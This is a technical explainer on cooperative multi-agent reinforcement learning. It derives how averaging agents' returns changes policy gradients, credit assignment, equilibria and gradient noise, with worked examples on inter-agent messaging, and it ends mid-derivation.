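# Shared returns and team rewards in cooperative reinforcement learning, and how they train agents to communicate

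## Cooperative agents, policy gradients and the credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes an environment, acts in it and receives numbers called rewards, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment towards a common goal. They may be robots carrying a load, vehicles crossing a junction or language models dividing up a piece of work. The designer has to decide whether each agent learns from its own rewards alone or from a signal that the whole team shares, such as the average of its members' rewards. This choice strongly affects communication, because a useful message often helps the agent that receives it more than the agent that sends it.

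### A team with partial views

Two robots are pushing a box. Each has only its own sensors, and exchanging messages takes time away from pushing. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, use this example to motivate the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), now the standard model of such problems. At each step, the environment is in a state that each agent may see only in part. Each agent receives its own observation and picks an action. Together, the actions influence the next state and earn the team a reward. One run from start to finish is an episode.

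Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the model as a tuple $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$, where

- $I$ is the set of $n$ agents and $S$ the set of states, with a distribution over starting states;
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, and a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ holds one action per agent;
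- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ moves the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$;
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team;
- $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations;
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards.

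An agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action $a_i$ given its local history $h_i$ of past actions and observations. Each agent uses only its own history, so the joint policy is a product, $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. This form rules out some joint policies. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues give an example in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, where one controller chooses a drink and another chooses food, and the best diet is milk with cereal nine times in ten and vodka with pickles otherwise. Two controllers that randomise independently cannot produce this diet, because they will sometimes serve vodka with cereal.

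The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, $G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$, and the team's aim is a joint policy with the highest expected return from the start. Finding an exact solution is feasible only for tiny problems. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, which means an exact algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Amato calculates that with four agents, four actions each, five possible observations and ten steps, the number of deterministic joint policies has more than 23 million digits. Practical methods therefore sample episodes and improve the policies a little at a time.

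### REINFORCE and its baseline

Policy gradient methods make these improvements by changing a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected return. The derivation is short for a single agent. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, let $\tau$ be an episode with return $G(\tau)$, and let $P_\theta(\tau)$ be its probability under the policy. The expected return is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)$. Since $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$,

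$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[ G(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) \right].$$

The probability of an episode multiplies together the environment's probabilities and the policy's. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the unknown workings of the environment drop out:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t G(\tau)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \right].$$

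An action cannot change rewards that came before it. Those rewards contribute nothing to the expected gradient, and leaving them out gives the update for each step of a sampled episode:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

This is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The factor $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ points in the direction that makes the sampled action more probable. The return $G_t$ sets how far to move in that direction, so actions followed by high returns gain the most probability. The learning rate $\alpha$ scales every step, and $\gamma^t$ gives less weight to later decisions, though many implementations omit it. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward, but he had no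 general proof of convergence and found the method very slow even where it succeeded.

Much of the slowness comes from noise, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the return. Suppose one of the robots pushes with probability $p = 0.25$ and otherwise waits, where $p$ is a logistic function of a single parameter $w$. Pushing brings a return of 10 and waiting a return of 6. For this policy, $\nabla \log \pi$ is $1 - p = 0.75$ after a push and $-p = -0.25$ after a wait. Without the learning rate, the updates to $w$ are as follows.

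| Baseline | Update after a push (probability 0.25) | Update after a wait (probability 0.75) | Expected update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 15.19 |
| 7 (the average return) | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The expected update is the same in every row. The baseline contributes $-b\,(0.25 \times 0.75 - 0.75 \times 0.25) = 0$ to it, and the same cancellation happens for any policy, because $\sum_a \pi(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = \nabla 1 = 0$. This holds as long as the baseline does not depend on the action just taken. It may depend on the history, and a learned estimate of the expected return is a common choice. Subtracting the baseline from the return gives the advantage, which measures how much better the return was than the baseline.

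The choice of baseline changes the noise a great deal. Without a baseline, every sampled wait makes waiting more likely, although waiting is the worse action, because its return of 6 is positive. Williams describes the result as a biased random walk that can end at the inferior action. The average return is the usual baseline, but the last row shows that another baseline gives less noise. In simulations by Peter Dayan that Williams cites, learning was only slightly faster with a variance-minimising baseline than with the mean.

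### Which moment mattered, and which agent

A return arrives after many decisions, only a few of which may have affected it. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) defines credit assignment as the problem of determining what actions contributed to outcomes. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". They distinguish temporal credit assignment, the problem of finding which moment mattered, from multi-agent credit assignment, where the problem is to find which agent mattered.

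Suppose the two robots act for 20 steps and receive a single reward when the box reaches its place. That reward is the only feedback on their 40 decisions. Williams describes the episodic version of his REINFORCE rule as spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times. Counting only the rewards that follow each action helps when rewards arrive along the way, but not here, where the only reward comes at the end.

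Assigning credit across agents is difficult for a different reason. Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad (2019), in *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents with a joint reward don't know their true share of it, so some may become "lazy". Exploration by an agent with a poor policy also lowers the reward of teammates that acted well. A baseline computed from one agent's own history does not solve this, because it subtracts the agent's average return but leaves in the effect of its teammates' actions in that episode.

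### Three reward arrangements

In the first arrangement, the environment gives each agent its own reward $r_{i,t}$, and the agent learns from its individual return $G_{i,t}$, which is computed from those rewards alone. For example, a robot that delivers a parcel receives the points for that delivery.

Training can also pool these individual returns. Every agent then learns from the shared return,

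$$\bar{G}_t = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} G_{j,t}.$$

If three robots have individual returns of 6, 0 and 3 and share the average, each learns from a return of 3. If the robot with 0 held a door open for the others, the shared return gives it credit that its own rewards missed, but if it stood idle, the shared return reinforces idleness. Summing the returns instead of averaging them multiplies the signal by the number of agents, $n$, which in plain REINFORCE has the same effect as a larger learning rate.

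Finally, the environment may issue a single team reward that every member receives. The Dec-POMDP is defined with this kind of reward. Williams also used it in the original REINFORCE paper, where he treated each unit of a neural network as a learning agent and broadcast one reward to all of them. Peshkin and colleagues extended the method to teams in which each agent observes only part of the environment. They showed that agents which each follow their own gradient on a team reward make the same updates as one learner adjusting all the policies together.

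Averaging individual returns changes the goal of learning as well as the signal. With separate rewards, the agents are in what Amato calls a partially observable stochastic game, in which their interests can diverge. Averaging the rewards turns that game into a Dec-POMDP whose reward is $R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i R_i$. If the environment already gives every agent the same team reward, averaging changes nothing. Experiments that compare individual with averaged returns can therefore find a difference only in tasks where the agents' rewards differ. If agents receive a common reward for the task but each is penalized for its own messages, averaging leaves the common reward unchanged and spreads the penalties evenly over the team.

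### Shared weights and central training

Teams often also use parameter sharing, in which all agents use one set of network weights, updated with every agent's experience. The agents can still behave differently because each feeds its own history into the network, and designers often add an agent's index to the input so that agents can specialise. Parameter sharing is most natural for agents with the same observations and actions, though Amato notes that it also works for agents that differ. A team can share weights without sharing returns, and vice versa.

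Cooperative systems also differ in what information agents can use during training and execution. A fully centralised system has one controller that reads every agent's history and picks the joint action. This scales poorly, since four agents with four actions each already have 256 joint actions. In a fully decentralised system, each agent learns and acts from its own information plus the reward. Most current work uses centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the training algorithm may use information from the whole team but each trained agent acts on its own history. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a design principle that covers many algorithms.

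The central information often goes into a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return and supplies the baseline. A central critic can take the state and everyone's actions as input, $Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, while each policy remains $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the critic may use any information the policies do not rely on, because it is not used during execution. A team with a shared reward needs only one such critic, but Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad observe that each agent needs its own when rewards are private.

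Amato reports that centralised critics often do about as well as decentralised ones, and sometimes worse. A critic that is given the true state but not the agents' histories can be badly wrong. In his example, agents can listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so a state-only critic assigns no value to listening. Such a critic could undervalue messages for the same reason, since a message may do nothing except inform other agents.

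Averaging returns is a modest form of centralized training, since something has to collect every agent's rewards. Once trained, the team no longer needs this step, because the policies never take rewards as input.

### Messages as actions

Agents can inform one another without a message channel by acting where others can observe them. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) calls this indirect communication. To model explicit messages, the designer adds the possible messages to the sender's actions and the receiver's observations, and subtracts any cost of sending from the reward. According to Amato, if messages were instant, noiseless and free, the best policy would be for every agent to share its observations at every step. Real channels have limits and costs, so agents have to learn what is worth transmitting.

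That involves two decisions (and often a third, whom to address). An agent decides whether to send anything at this step, a yes-or-no choice that many systems give to a learned communication gate, and it decides what the message contains. Write $g_i = 1$ for sending and $m_i$ for the content. For discrete messages, with the physical action chosen separately, the policy factors as

$$\pi_i(a_i, g_i, m_i \mid h_i) = \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; \pi_i(g_i \mid h_i)\; \pi_i(m_i \mid h_i, g_i).$$

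The logarithm again turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each decision's log-probability by the same return. The term for message content is zero on steps where the agent stays silent, so an agent that rarely sends messages gets little training in what to say.

Messages raise both credit problems at once. Suppose one robot reports the box's position at step 3, and the other turns towards the box at step 4 and earns a reward at step 15. The benefit comes late and goes to a different agent. If the sender learns from its individual return and pays a small penalty for sending the message, the message may affect that return only through the penalty. REINFORCE will then, on average, make the sender less likely to report the box again.

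## What averaging returns does to each agent's gradient

Averaging the agents' returns gives a sender credit for the reward its message earns a teammate, but it also reduces the weight of the sender's own rewards in its gradient.

### The cross terms

Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of agent $i$, separate from everyone else's, and let $J_j = \mathbb{E}[G_j]$ be agent $j$'s expected individual return over an episode. This return can depend on every agent's parameters, since any agent may influence what happens to $j$. The derivation for a single agent carries over with one change. Because the joint policy is a product, the log-probability of an episode is a sum with one term per agent and step, and only agent $i$'s own terms contain $\theta_i$. For any two agents $i$ and $j$,

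$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_j = \mathbb{E}\left[ G_j\, S_i \right], \qquad S_i = \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}).$$

When $j = i$, the formula is ordinary REINFORCE on an individual return. When $j \neq i$, it is a cross term that measures how changing agent $i$'s policy affects agent $j$'s expected return.

An agent that learns from its individual return follows $\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i$. If the team shares the average $\bar{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j J_j$, the same agent follows

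$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \bar{J} = \frac{1}{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} \nabla_{\theta_i} J_j.$$

Subtracting the individual gradient from the shared one gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \bar{J} - \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} \nabla_{\theta_i} J_j - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i.$$

In a team of $n$ agents, averaging returns adds the effect of agent $i$'s actions on its teammates' returns to its gradient and cuts the weight on its own return from 1 to $1/n$. In a team of ten, an agent's own return has a weight of one tenth, the same as each teammate's.

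Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, proved the corresponding theorem for agents that maximise the team's long-run average reward. Their version shows that an agent can compute $S_i$ without knowing its teammates' policies, but also needs an estimate of the joint action's value to the whole team, which it can't get from its own rewards.

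Training on individual rewards sets all the cross terms to zero, as Le and Ta (2026) point out in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*. They compared individual rewards with the team total on six tasks from level-based foraging, a gridworld in which agents collect food and some items need several agents at once. Both baselines build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to REINFORCE that limits how far each update moves the policy. With a central critic, the score was 0.58 on individual rewards and 0.77 on the team total. With a separate critic for each agent, the scores were 0.66 and 0.68. The cross terms evidently help a lot in some systems and little in others, partly because a team signal is also noisier.

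### An action that helps someone else

Suppose two agents each decide once whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. Each policy is a logistic function of one parameter, and both agents currently help half the time, so $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.5 after helping and −0.5 after not helping. The four outcomes are equally likely and give agent 1 the following updates, before multiplying by the learning rate.

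| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Individual returns | Shared return | Update from individual return | Update from shared return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps | helps | 2 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| helps | doesn't | −1 and 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| doesn't | helps | 3 and −1 | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| doesn't | doesn't | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | | **−0.25** | **0.25** |

The individual return trains agent 1 to stop helping. Agent 2's help adds 3 to agent 1's return whatever agent 1 does, so it cancels out of agent 1's average gradient. That leaves only the 1 that agent 1 loses by helping, and the gradient is $-1 \times 0.25$. Under the shared return, agent 1's help lowers its return by 0.5 and raises it by 1.5, so the gradient is $1 \times 0.25$. If training continues, agents with individual returns end up never helping and earn 0 each, while agents with shared returns end up always helping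 and earn 2 each.

More generally, suppose an agent takes an action with probability $p$, and the action lowers its own reward by $c$ and raises its teammates' rewards by a total of $b$. Sending a message that lowers the sender's reward is one example. The gradient is $-c\,p(1-p)$ with individual returns and $\frac{b-c}{n}\,p(1-p)$ with the shared return, where $n$ is the number of agents. Whenever $b > c$, the action helps the team as a whole and the shared gradient favors it, however many agents there are, although the gradient gets smaller as the team grows.

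The average return doesn't depend on which agent gains or loses reward. If only agent 1 can help, the shared return still trains it to help every time, even though it loses 1 in each episode while agent 2 gains 3. The operator of a robot team would want this, but it may not suit agents with different owners.

### Teammates out of reach

Many pairs of agents have no influence on each other, and their cross terms are zero. Suppose agent $i$'s action at step $t$ cannot affect the later rewards of agent $j$. Given the episode so far, agent $j$'s remaining return $G_{j,t}$ then has the same expected value whichever action agent $i$ takes. It acts like a baseline:

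$$\mathbb{E}\left[ G_{j,t}\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}) \right] = \mathbb{E}\left[ \mathbb{E}[G_{j,t} \mid \text{past}] \sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid h_{i,t})\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid h_{i,t}) \right] = 0.$$

Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021) use this argument in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* to prove that an agent can drop the rewards of teammates it cannot affect without biasing its gradient. In their factory example, robot 1 puts wheels on a conveyor belt, robot 2 puts car bodies on it and robot 3 assembles the cars. Robots 1 and 2 can ignore each other's rewards as long as neither gets in the other's way, but both have to count robot 3's rewards because its work depends on theirs.

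Le and Ta show that agent $j$'s rewards contribute to agent $i$'s expected gradient only from the first step at which $i$ could have influenced $j$, directly or through other agents. If one robot reports the box's position at step 3 and the other can first react at step 4, the second robot's rewards before step 4 don't affect the expected gradient for that message, though they still add noise to individual updates.

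For an agent that cannot affect anyone else, the shared gradient is the individual gradient divided by $n$. It points in the same direction, so averaging gives this agent nothing new to learn.

Whether one agent can affect another also depends on their current policies. If a receiver ignores its messages, the sender cannot affect it through them, even if they contain exactly what the receiver needs. The sender's cross term is then zero, and if messages are penalized, only the penalty remains in the gradient. Averaging can reinforce useful messages only once the receiver has begun to respond to them.

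### Why separate objectives may not add up

When agents learn from individual returns, each tries to increase its own objective, but there may be no single objective that their combined updates increase. In the helping game, let $p$ and $q$ be the two agents' probabilities of helping. Their expected returns are $J_1 = -p + 3q$ and $J_2 = -q + 3p$. Agent 1 can change only $p$ and agent 2 only $q$, so together they perform gradient ascent on $-p - q$. The average return is $p + q$, so the two agents move in exactly the wrong direction for the team.

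The two agents in that game are jointly maximising a single function. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) gives the condition for this. The effect of agent 2's parameters on agent 1's gradient must equal the effect of agent 1's parameters on agent 2's gradient, and the same must hold for every other pair of agents. Games that meet this condition are called potential games, and most games do not meet it.

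Suppose one robot earns a point when the two choose the same corridor, and the other earns a point when they choose different ones. If $p$ and $q$ are their probabilities of taking the left corridor, the effect of $q$ on the first robot's gradient is 2, and the effect of $p$ on the second's is −2. The first robot keeps adjusting its policy to match the second's, while the second keeps adjusting to differ, so their policies circle without settling. Mazumdar and colleagues show that separate updates can also behave chaotically, or settle where one agent could do better by changing its policy.

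Averaging rules out this kind of conflict because it gives all agents the same objective, so the condition holds automatically. In the corridor example, the shared return is 0.5 whatever the robots do, so the gradient is zero and the chase stops, but stopping it does not increase the team's return.

### Separate updates on a common return

Peshkin and colleagues proved an equivalence between separate and joint learning. They compared a team of independent learners with one joint learner that holds all the parameters $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)$ and acts through the same product policy. When all agents receive the same return $G$, the equivalence holds for every update, not only on average.

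1. The joint learner and the team generate episodes with the same probabilities. In both cases the probability of an episode is the environment's part multiplied by $\prod_t \prod_i \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$.
2. After an episode, the joint learner changes its parameters by $\alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$. The part of this update that concerns $\theta_k$ is $\alpha\, G \sum_t \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_k} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$. Only agent $k$'s probabilities contain $\theta_k$, so this equals $\alpha\, G\, S_k$.
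3. Agent $k$, working alone with its own history and the common return, also computes $\alpha\, G\, S_k$.

The joint learner and the team therefore end up with the same parameters if they start with the same parameters and learn from the same episodes. No agent has to know what its teammates saw or did, but they all have to learn at the same time. The result also holds for averaged returns, with $\bar{G}$ in place of $G$. Agents with different rewards then learn as if one program were adjusting all of them to raise the team average. If each agent subtracts its own baseline, the match holds only in expectation.

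A similar result covers agents that share weights. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a communicating team with the gradient

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_i \sum_j A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_j \right] = \mathbb{E}\left[ \Big( \sum_i A_i \Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \prod_j \pi_j \right],$$

where $A_i$ is agent $i$'s advantage. Every agent's advantage reinforces every agent's actions. The right-hand side is the policy gradient for the sum of returns, and they prove that it converges to a local maximum under standard conditions on the policy, the critic and the learning rates. Parameter sharing with individual returns would keep only the terms with $i = j$. The agents would pool their experience, but no action would get credit for a teammate's reward.

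### How a team can settle for less

Gradient ascent on the right objective doesn't guarantee reaching its maximum. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this with a game from Craig Boutilier. In the first state, agent 1 alone chooses between a safe branch and a risky one. The safe branch gives the team a reward of 5 whatever happens next. On the risky branch, each agent picks action *a* or *b*, and the team receives 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't.

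Let $x$ be the probability that agent 1 takes the risky branch, and let $y$ and $z$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 then pick *a*. Leaving out discounting, the expected return and its derivatives are

$$V = 5(1 - x) + 10x(2y - 1)(2z - 1),$$

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} = 10(2y-1)(2z-1) - 5, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial y} = 20x(2z-1), \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial z} = 20x(2y-1).$$

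If every choice probability starts at one half, the derivatives are −5, 0 and 0. The first update makes agent 1 less likely to take the risky branch but doesn't help either agent learn to match. The risky branch is worthwhile only when the agents match more than three quarters of the time. Both derivatives for matching contain the factor $x$, so they shrink as agent 1 learns to avoid the risky branch.

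At $x = 0$ the team earns 5, half of what it could. As long as $z$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Agent 1 would lose by taking the risky branch with a partner this unpredictable, and agent 2 gains nothing by becoming more predictable on a branch the team never visits.

In the experiment by Peshkin and colleagues, however, all ten runs ended close to the maximum of 10, although they typically moved towards the safe policy at first. Softmax policies never give an action a probability of exactly zero, so the agents still took the risky branch occasionally, and those rare visits were enough for them to learn to match. A shorter training run might well have stopped at 5. Agents that have to agree on what their messages mean may face a similar problem. If sending a message carries a penalty, it raises the team's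 return only once the receiver interprets the message fairly reliably, and by then the sender may have learned to stay silent.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, describe a trap that is harder to leave. Two agents each choose *a* or *b* once. The team earns 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b* and 0 otherwise. If the agents choose *a* with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected return is $2pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $3q - 1$. If both probabilities start below one third, each agent learns to choose *a* less often, and the team ends up earning 1.

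Small random changes don't help here, because any small move away from "both choose *b*" lowers the return. A central controller that could set the probability of each pair of actions would not get stuck, since its expected return is the probability that both choose *b* plus twice the probability that both choose *a*. The agents get stuck because each changes its policy while the other's stays nearly the same.

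### Local optima and Nash equilibria

Gradient ascent stops when no small change to the agents' policies improves the shared return, even if the agents change together. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can improve it by changing alone, however large the change. Some policies meet both conditions, but neither condition implies the other.

A local optimum is not always an equilibrium. Peshkin and colleagues consider an agent whose expected return, given its teammate's policy, has two peaks of different heights. The team can settle at the lower peak even though that agent could increase its return by switching to the higher one.

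The converse does not always hold, since a strict Nash equilibrium, where any change by a single agent makes things worse, may not be a local optimum. Peshkin and colleagues state that it always is, but their proof considers only changes to one agent's parameters at a time, not changes that agents make together. Mazumdar and colleagues give a family of counterexamples. In one, two agents choose numbers $u$ and $v$ and both receive $3uv - u^2 - v^2$. At $u = v = 0$, either agent loses by moving alone, but if both move to the same small number $s$, each gains $s^2$. This point is a saddle, and Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient ascent with suitably small steps avoids such points from almost every start.

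The theorem does hold in a simpler setting. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) covers agents that all see the full state and store a separate probability for each action in each state. If every state has some chance of occurring, the points where gradient ascent stops are exactly the Nash equilibria. When the agents also have identical rewards, strict equilibria are strict local maxima, and equilibria in which every action keeps some probability are saddle points. The paper notes that the result for strict equilibria fails in other settings, so it gives no guarantee for neural network policies.

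Softmax policies and partial views, both common in real systems, further weaken the link between a zero gradient and an equilibrium. According to *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (2022), a softmax policy that has become deterministic has a zero gradient even if it is not an equilibrium, because it never tries the other actions. Zhang, Shi and colleagues describe an agent that steers a system it cannot see and has a zero gradient at a return of 2/3, although another policy would return 10/13. The agent would not get stuck there, since 2/3 is the lowest return available to it and any noise would push it towards a higher one.

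Teams learn faster in exchange for weaker guarantees. In the simple setting, *Gradient play in stochastic games* bounds the number of steps to an approximate equilibrium, and this bound grows with the sum of the agents' action counts. The comparable bound for one central learner grows with their product. For ten agents with four actions each, the sum is 40 and the product is 1,048,576. The central learner, however, is certain to approach the best joint policy.

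### Average or sum

Zhang, Yang and colleagues maximise the average of the agents' rewards, while Freed and colleagues, Le and Ta, and Blumenkamp and Prorok maximise the sum. Both objectives rank joint policies in the same order, and in plain REINFORCE the sum's extra factor of $n$ only acts like a larger learning rate. Many implementations also rescale advantages to a standard size, which cancels the factor.

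The choice between summing and averaging returns does matter when another part of the training has a fixed scale. Gradient clipping, for example, caps the length of each update. With ten agents, summing the returns makes the gradient ten times as long as averaging them would, so clipping shortens more of the updates.

With an entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their choices random, averaging can change the outcome of learning as well as its speed. Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove that if the bonus is strong enough, learning can settle at only one point. Suppose the payoffs of 2 and 1 in their game are the totals of the two agents' rewards, and the bonus has a weight of 0.2. Agents that learn from the total can still get stuck choosing *b* nearly all the time. Averaging halves the payoffs but not the bonus, so the same weight is then enough to make both agents end up choosing *a*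 about 99% of the time, wherever they start. Too strong a bonus reduces what the agents earn. With a weight of 0.8 on the total, they choose *a* only 89% of the time and earn about 1.6 instead of 2.

The effect of a message penalty also depends on the scale and on when training subtracts the penalty. Suppose a team has ten agents, and a message earns one teammate a reward of 3 but carries a penalty of 0.5 for sending it.

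| Training signal | Net effect of sending |
|---|---|
| Sender's individual return | −0.5 |
| Sum of returns, penalties included | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Average of returns, penalties included | (3 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.25 |
| Average of task rewards, with the sender's full penalty subtracted afterwards | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |

If the penalty is part of the reward before averaging, both the sum and the average encourage the useful message. If the full penalty is instead subtracted from the sender's return after averaging, the same message lowers that return.

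Averaging can also weaken the penalty for sending messages. Suppose the environment gives all ten agents the same task reward, a message raises that reward by 0.3, and only the sender receives the penalty of 0.5. The sender's individual return falls by 0.2, but the shared return rises by 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 because averaging spreads the penalty over the team. In such a task, agents trained on averaged returns may send more messages simply because the penalty for each one is a tenth as large.

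## Why the team signal gets noisier as agents are added

The shared return mixes the effect of an agent's own actions with everything that happened to its teammates in the same episode. The expected gradient still points towards a higher team return, but in a large team an agent may need many more episodes to learn whether an action helped.

### One action among many returns

Suppose $n$ agents have independent individual returns, each with standard deviation $s$. Their sum has variance $ns^2$, so their average has variance $s^2/n$ and standard deviation $s/\sqrt{n}$. Now suppose an action raises the return of the agent that takes it by $d$ and affects nobody else. It raises the shared return by only $d/n$, and the ratio of signal to noise is

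$$\frac{d/n}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{d}{s}.$$

With the individual return, the ratio is $d/s$. Averaging a gradient estimate over $m$ episodes multiplies its ratio by $\sqrt{m}$, so the agent needs $n$ times as many episodes to learn equally well from the shared return.

The result reverses for an action that raises everyone's return by $d$. The signal is $d$, the noise is still $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the signal-to-noise ratio is $\sqrt{n}\, d/s$. The agent needs only $1/n$ as many episodes as it would with its individual return, because averaging reduces the noise but not the signal.

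The table below is for a team of 100 with $d = 1$ and $s = 5$. The agent takes the action half the time and subtracts the average return as a baseline. The last column gives the number of episodes after which the averaged gradient is twice its standard error.

| Training signal | Returns the action raises | Signal | Noise | Ratio | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual return | The agent's own | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 400 |
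| Shared return | The agent's own | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| Shared return | Everyone's | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

Summing the returns instead of averaging them would leave these ratios unchanged.

Many actions fall between these extremes. If an action raises the returns of $k$ agents, including the one that took it, by $d$ each, the ratio under the shared return is $k/\sqrt{n}$ times $d/s$. Averaging therefore speeds up learning only if $k$ is greater than $\sqrt{n}$, so in a team of 100 the action must help more than ten agents.

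A sender that learns from its individual return never learns the value of a message that helps only a teammate. With the shared return, it can, but it needs about 40,000 episodes in the example.

### Returns that rise and fall together

Agents in the same episode often share their luck. A difficult starting layout, for example, may lower everyone's return. If every pair of returns has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

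$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{G}) = \frac{s^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right].$$

A correlation of 0.1 raises the noise in the team of 100 from 0.5 to about 1.65. An action that helps only its own agent then takes about 436,000 episodes instead of 40,000, and one that helps everyone takes 44 instead of 4. With positive correlation, adding agents cannot reduce the noise below $s\sqrt{\rho}$, so averaging over a still larger team helps little, even for actions that help everyone. A baseline can remove some of this common noise if it depends on the noise's cause, such as the starting layout.

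Negative correlation has the opposite effect. When two robots compete for the same parcels, one robot's gain is the other's loss, so the two partly cancel in the average.

Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split the variance of a team's advantage into one agent's part, its teammates' part and twice the covariance between the two. They conclude that the variance of the gradient grows about linearly with the number of agents. Linear growth is right for a sum of uncorrelated returns, but if the returns have a fixed positive correlation, the variance of their sum eventually grows with the square of the team's size.

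### Exploration by teammates

Teammates create noise even in an environment without any luck, because they choose their own actions at random while they learn. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, measured this noise by comparing two gradient estimates for agent $i$. Both use the same team reward and have the same expected value. One multiplies $\nabla \log \pi_i$ by the joint action's value $Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The other uses $Q_i(s, a_i)$, which averages that value over everything the teammates might have done. The variance of the first exceeds that of the second by at most

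$$\frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2} \sum_{j \neq i} \epsilon_j^2 \;\le\; (n-1)\, \frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Here $B_i$ is the largest possible length of $\nabla \log \pi_i$, $\epsilon_j$ is the largest advantage, in absolute value, that agent $j$'s action can have when the other agents' actions are fixed, and $\epsilon$ is the largest $\epsilon_j$ in the team. The extra variance can therefore grow linearly with the number of agents and quadratically with $\epsilon$.

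The proof first uses the equal expected values to write the difference in variance as the average of

$$\|\nabla \log \pi_i\|^2\, \left(Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) - Q_i(s, a_i)\right)^2.$$

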